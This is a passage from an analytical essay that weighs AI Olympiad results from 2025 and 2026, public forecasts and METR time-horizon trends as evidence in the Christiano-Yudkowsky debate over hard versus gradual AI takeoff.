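This speed fits Christiano's 2022 argument that a gold would be evidence of hard takeoff because "sociological facts and engineering effort" might limit progress more than the steady growth of models does. Wyeth reached a similar conclusion in 2025 without mentioning takeoff. He thought the problems needed challenging proofs but only routine techniques, and that if current methods could reach such a goal, the date depended mainly on priorities and the developers' skill. If that is true of an Olympiad gold, it could also be true of a more dangerous ability, which might be achievable for a year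 or two before a good team decided to pursue it.

But Brown said the small team's work would have been impossible without years of research and engineering by many others at OpenAI. The goal was not obscure either. Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia Capital, recalled that an Olympiad gold was on Altman's slides when he pitched the company to her firm in 2021. Yudkowsky had imagined the decisive system as a strange prototype that received little of the industry's money. Three people building on one of the world's most expensive research programmes are a poor example of that.

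The near-simultaneous results are stronger evidence against the hard-takeoff reading. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI, with a method that Brown called "a bit different", and Harmonic's theorem prover solved the same five problems. If one unexpected idea had produced the jump, one company should have been well ahead for a while. In 2021, Christiano accepted that AlphaZero was years ahead of its competition and attributed its lead to how few people were working on Go. By 2025, several companies were working on Olympiad mathematics, and they finished almost together, as one would expect from his generalisation about crowded fields.

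The tie may exaggerate how close the companies were. The 2025 paper had five accessible problems and one extremely hard one, so systems of quite different ability could easily get the same score. The companies had also had years to learn from one another's published work and hire one another's staff. Even so, no company had a visible lead, and a hard takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky feared would probably need one system, or a few, to get far ahead of the rest.

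### The case for gradual progress

Epoch AI gives the most detailed argument that nothing sudden happened. In its view, solving the first five problems was "only incremental progress", mainly in reliability, and the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Deep Think had already solved a harder problem at the USAMO. In March, when almost every score was close to zero, Epoch AI had already written that models such as o3-mini seemed to have much of the ability these problems require and might need only minor improvements.

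The public models' results at the 2025 Olympiad support this. MathArena gave each model four attempts at every problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 at least once and earned a good part of the marks on problems 4 and 5. MathArena described the remaining errors on those two as "relatively minor logical issues" and expected models to improve significantly once developers dealt with them. MathArena's knockout procedure used roughly ten to a hundred times the computing power of a single answer. Epoch AI concluded that extra computing power alone took a public model much of the way to gold.

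On this account, the jump in scores from 5% to 83% was sharper than the improvement in underlying ability. A proof with one gap can earn very few points, so a model that can almost write complete proofs scores very low until it improves slightly.

This supports Christiano's view less than it first appears to. A model that has most of the raw material but scores near zero resembles the nearly critical reactor Yudkowsky described in 2021. Someone watching only the scores would have had about four months' warning.

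But Christiano had argued that observers who cared about a field would see a gap closing, not that every measure would rise evenly. Epoch AI did see part of the gap closing, since it noticed the raw material in March. Its forecast for language models was still too low, so seeing this did not enable it to predict how soon the gap would disappear.

Whether the progress looks smooth also depends on which systems one counts.

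| Date | System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | OpenAI's theorem prover | Two problems adapted from the IMO | Formal proofs, problems from past contests |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 | Formal proofs, up to three days for some problems |
| March 2025 | Most language models tested | About 2 of 42 or less | USAMO, written proofs |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | 49%, or about 21 of 42 | USAMO, Google's own figure |
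| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind models | 35 of 42 | IMO, written proofs within the time limit |

The best Olympiad score by any kind of AI rose by one problem between 2024 and 2025, and the time needed fell sharply, while general language models considered alone improved very rapidly over four months. The argument over EfficientZero had raised the same problem of where to draw a field's boundaries. Counting every system seems fairer here because the wager was about any AI, but the language-model results are more relevant to general systems, which worried both men.

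Public forecasts are another measure of how much warning people had. According to a tally that circulated after the announcement, the median predicted date for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. The biggest change, fourteen years, came well before any system could have won a medal.

Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that sceptics tend to keep calling a development distant until about two years before it happens. The median forecast did somewhat better than his rule suggests, since three years ahead it was already within four years of the correct date. But it was too late every time. Mikhail Samin, who had bet in 2023 on a probability above 70% for a gold by 2027, thought the markets had been "incredibly underpriced", especially in the final year.

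### Perfect scores in 2026

At the next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, multiple AI systems scored 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. That would mean they solved even the problem the jury had chosen as the hardest. The essay treats this as the easiest of its mathematics milestones and calls it "decisively achieved".

A perfect score needs the same scrutiny as the 2025 golds. Its meaning depends on who marked the proofs, whether the systems kept to the students' time limit, how many attempts each company made before reporting one, and how hard the paper was. Problem 6 in 2025 was exceptionally hard, so solving a more typical problem 6 would be a smaller step. Without independent marking, the scores are best treated as the companies' own claims, though it would be hard to explain perfect scores from several companies by generous marking alone.

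If the scores are right, the best results at three consecutive Olympiads were 28, 35 and 42, an increase of one full problem a year. This is consistent with the smooth climb Christiano expected, but the scores would look much the same if ability had jumped far beyond what the last problem required, because the scale stops at 42 and has only six steps for a system that gets no partial credit.

Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and none did. He had identified the right obstacle for that year, since the one problem that the gold-level models failed to solve was in hard combinatorics. But AI systems apparently solved the hardest problem in the following year's contest.

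In 2021, Yudkowsky made a weak prediction that the time between an AI's first success at a task and its surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking. Go programs went from the level of a strong amateur in 2012 to beating Lee Sedol in 2016. In Olympiad mathematics, AI went from solving a couple of adapted problems in early 2022 to a reported perfect score in mid-2026. Both took about four years, so this comparison shows no shrinking. The comparison is rough because each period could be measured from several different starting points, and because a perfect Olympiad score matches the best school students, not the best mathematicians.

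Progress in research is more relevant to takeoff than contest results, since a machine that can do research might help build its successor. Mathematicians were cautious about such progress in July 2025. Kevin Buzzard recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an Olympiad gold, he was in no position to help any research mathematician. He called it a "big open question" whether machines would get from school techniques to modern research. Litt, whom Willison (2025) quotes, listed possible obstacles to machines doing research without human help, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought some or all of them might be solved soon or already have been solved, but warned against reading too much into recent progress.

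A year later, some of that gap had closed. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months. It lists writing a publishable paper from scratch as a separate milestone. Most people in 2021, including Christiano, would have considered this fast progress. It also came in the order a gradual view would suggest, with contest problems first and then some open questions.

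### Did the models need something new?

In 2021, Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence has a core that GPT-3 lacked, while Christiano expected routine improvements to be enough. A gold medal for a general language model seems to support Christiano's view, especially because Yudkowsky had suspected that theorem proving needed a new idea.

The point is weak because the two companies did more than enlarge an old model. Wei said his team had succeeded by "breaking new ground in general-purpose reinforcement learning" and by using far more computing power during the test. One could call this a routine improvement on o1, which itself improved on earlier language models, or say that training models to reason was the missing idea and that progress took off once somebody had it. Neither man had said in advance how big a change would count as new, so each could fit the 2025 models into his own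 account.

The problems were also a poor test of whether a core exists. Many contestants recombine techniques from their training, and a sceptic might say that the models did the same, which would not require any deep ability. In the comments under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, one reader remembered a competitor at the Physics Olympiads as "a mobile library" of past problems, and another, who had met several IMO gold medallists, expected that most had read dozens of olympiad books. If people can win gold partly by recognising familiar patterns, then a machine's gold cannot show that it has an ability that earlier models lacked, or that no such ability exists.

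Christiano had not expected a language model to win gold. He wrote on Manifold that he had thought it "very unlikely" that one could do hard combinatorics problems with no standard method, and he considered a more traditional theorem prover the main danger to his forecast. The 2025 results are consistent with his judgement about combinatorics, since the models failed on problem 6, but they show that he gave too little weight to the possibility that a language model could win gold without solving such a problem.

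### Could anyone have predicted it from a trend?

Christiano had said in 2022 that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. By 2025, one candidate was the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

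*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* applies this measure to the Olympiad. HCAST is one of METR's task sets. The post starts from a horizon of 20 minutes and doubles it three times, to 160 minutes. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the typical problem would be within that horizon. The post concludes that a gold for a pure language model was "not unlikely".

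The arithmetic supports a modest version of this claim. Gold in 2025 required five complete solutions out of six. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would have a 7/64 chance, or about 11%, of solving at least five. Because the 90 minutes allowed per problem is shorter than the 160-minute horizon, the chance on each should be somewhat better than 50%. At 60% per problem, the chance of gold would be about 23%, and at 70% about 42%. All three figures are higher than Christiano's 8%, and the last two are higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, but none makes gold more likely than not.

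One reader replied to the post that the words "was predictable" made them suspicious, because anyone can adjust a method until it gives the known answer. Another pointed out that including unreleased models distorts the doubling time. For example, OpenAI's unreleased o3 of December 2024 probably had a longer horizon in mathematics than the version the company later sold. There is also little reason to expect horizons for software and for Olympiad proofs to match.

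Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 about trend lines that people choose once they know the outcome. His complaint applies fairly well here. The measure existed before the contest, which makes the post better than a curve drawn purely from hindsight, but few people seem to have used it to forecast a gold beforehand.

Wei described a similar progression when he announced OpenAI's result. He compared four tests by how long their problems take the best humans, from about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems) to one minute for MATH, ten for AIME and a hundred for the IMO. The series has no dates, and nobody chose the four tests in advance, so it illustrates steady progress but is only weak evidence for it.

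METR's later measurements show faster growth since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes and the later Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. It put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about seventeenfold in a year, and at the slower one less than fourfold. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

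Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have extrapolated a trend with two years of data behind it, so a long run of regular doublings could not have shown which of them was right. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards, though he would not say which. This one did, but the doubling time shortened rather than progress coming in a single leap. Christiano had also expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, so a change of this size fits his account at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

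METR's measure may fail when it would be most useful, during a jump in capability. By May 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's current tasks could measure, so METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart could show that a model was beyond that limit but not how far.

### A mistake about timelines

In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one reader admitted losing track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement, then remembered that people tended to confuse slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. A timeline is a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, which is separate from takeoff speed. Someone can expect advanced AI within ten years and still expect it to come gradually.

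Christiano's forecast failed because of his timeline. His case for a gradual takeoff never required an Olympiad gold to be far away. If anything, for any given date at which the most powerful AI arrives, a gradual takeoff should include more impressive achievements beforehand than a hard one would. A gold medal several years before any economic transformation fits easily with a gradual takeoff, although Christiano's 2022 figures implied that gold was more likely if a hard takeoff was coming.

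People who gave gold a high probability often had reasons unrelated to takeoff. The LessWrong user who bet $500 in early 2023 reasoned that AlphaZero's method needed a network to suggest promising moves, and that language models were becoming good enough to do this for proofs. AlphaProof worked roughly like that in 2024, but the AI systems that won gold in 2025 wrote ordinary prose without a proof checker. Samin gave gold a higher probability than Yudkowsky did, and he also thinks it more than 70% likely that AI will kill everyone. Both Samin and the LessWrong user expected fast progress, which was enough to make their forecasts better than Christiano's and Yudkowsky's, whatever they thought about sudden jumps.

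Christiano had said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to about 40%, or somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problem. When the gold came, one commentator noted that many people were already far above 40% for 2040, and that some gave the same probability for dates like 2029. The Olympiad was only a small part of the evidence that had changed their views.

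Part of Christiano's mistake does bear on takeoff, because he underestimated how far a neglected field could go once companies took it seriously. In 2021 he had allowed for easy gains and much higher spending in theorem proving, but still thought they had only about a 1% chance of producing a gold by 2024. His case for a gradual takeoff assumes that the work leading to the most powerful AI will already be crowded, with few easy gains left. If he misjudged the easy gains in mathematics, he could misjudge them elsewhere, such as in methods for training AI to do AI research. That would be a reason for him to give hard takeoff somewhat more weight, though a field that had attracted little investment in 2021 is weak evidence about one that now attracts a great deal.
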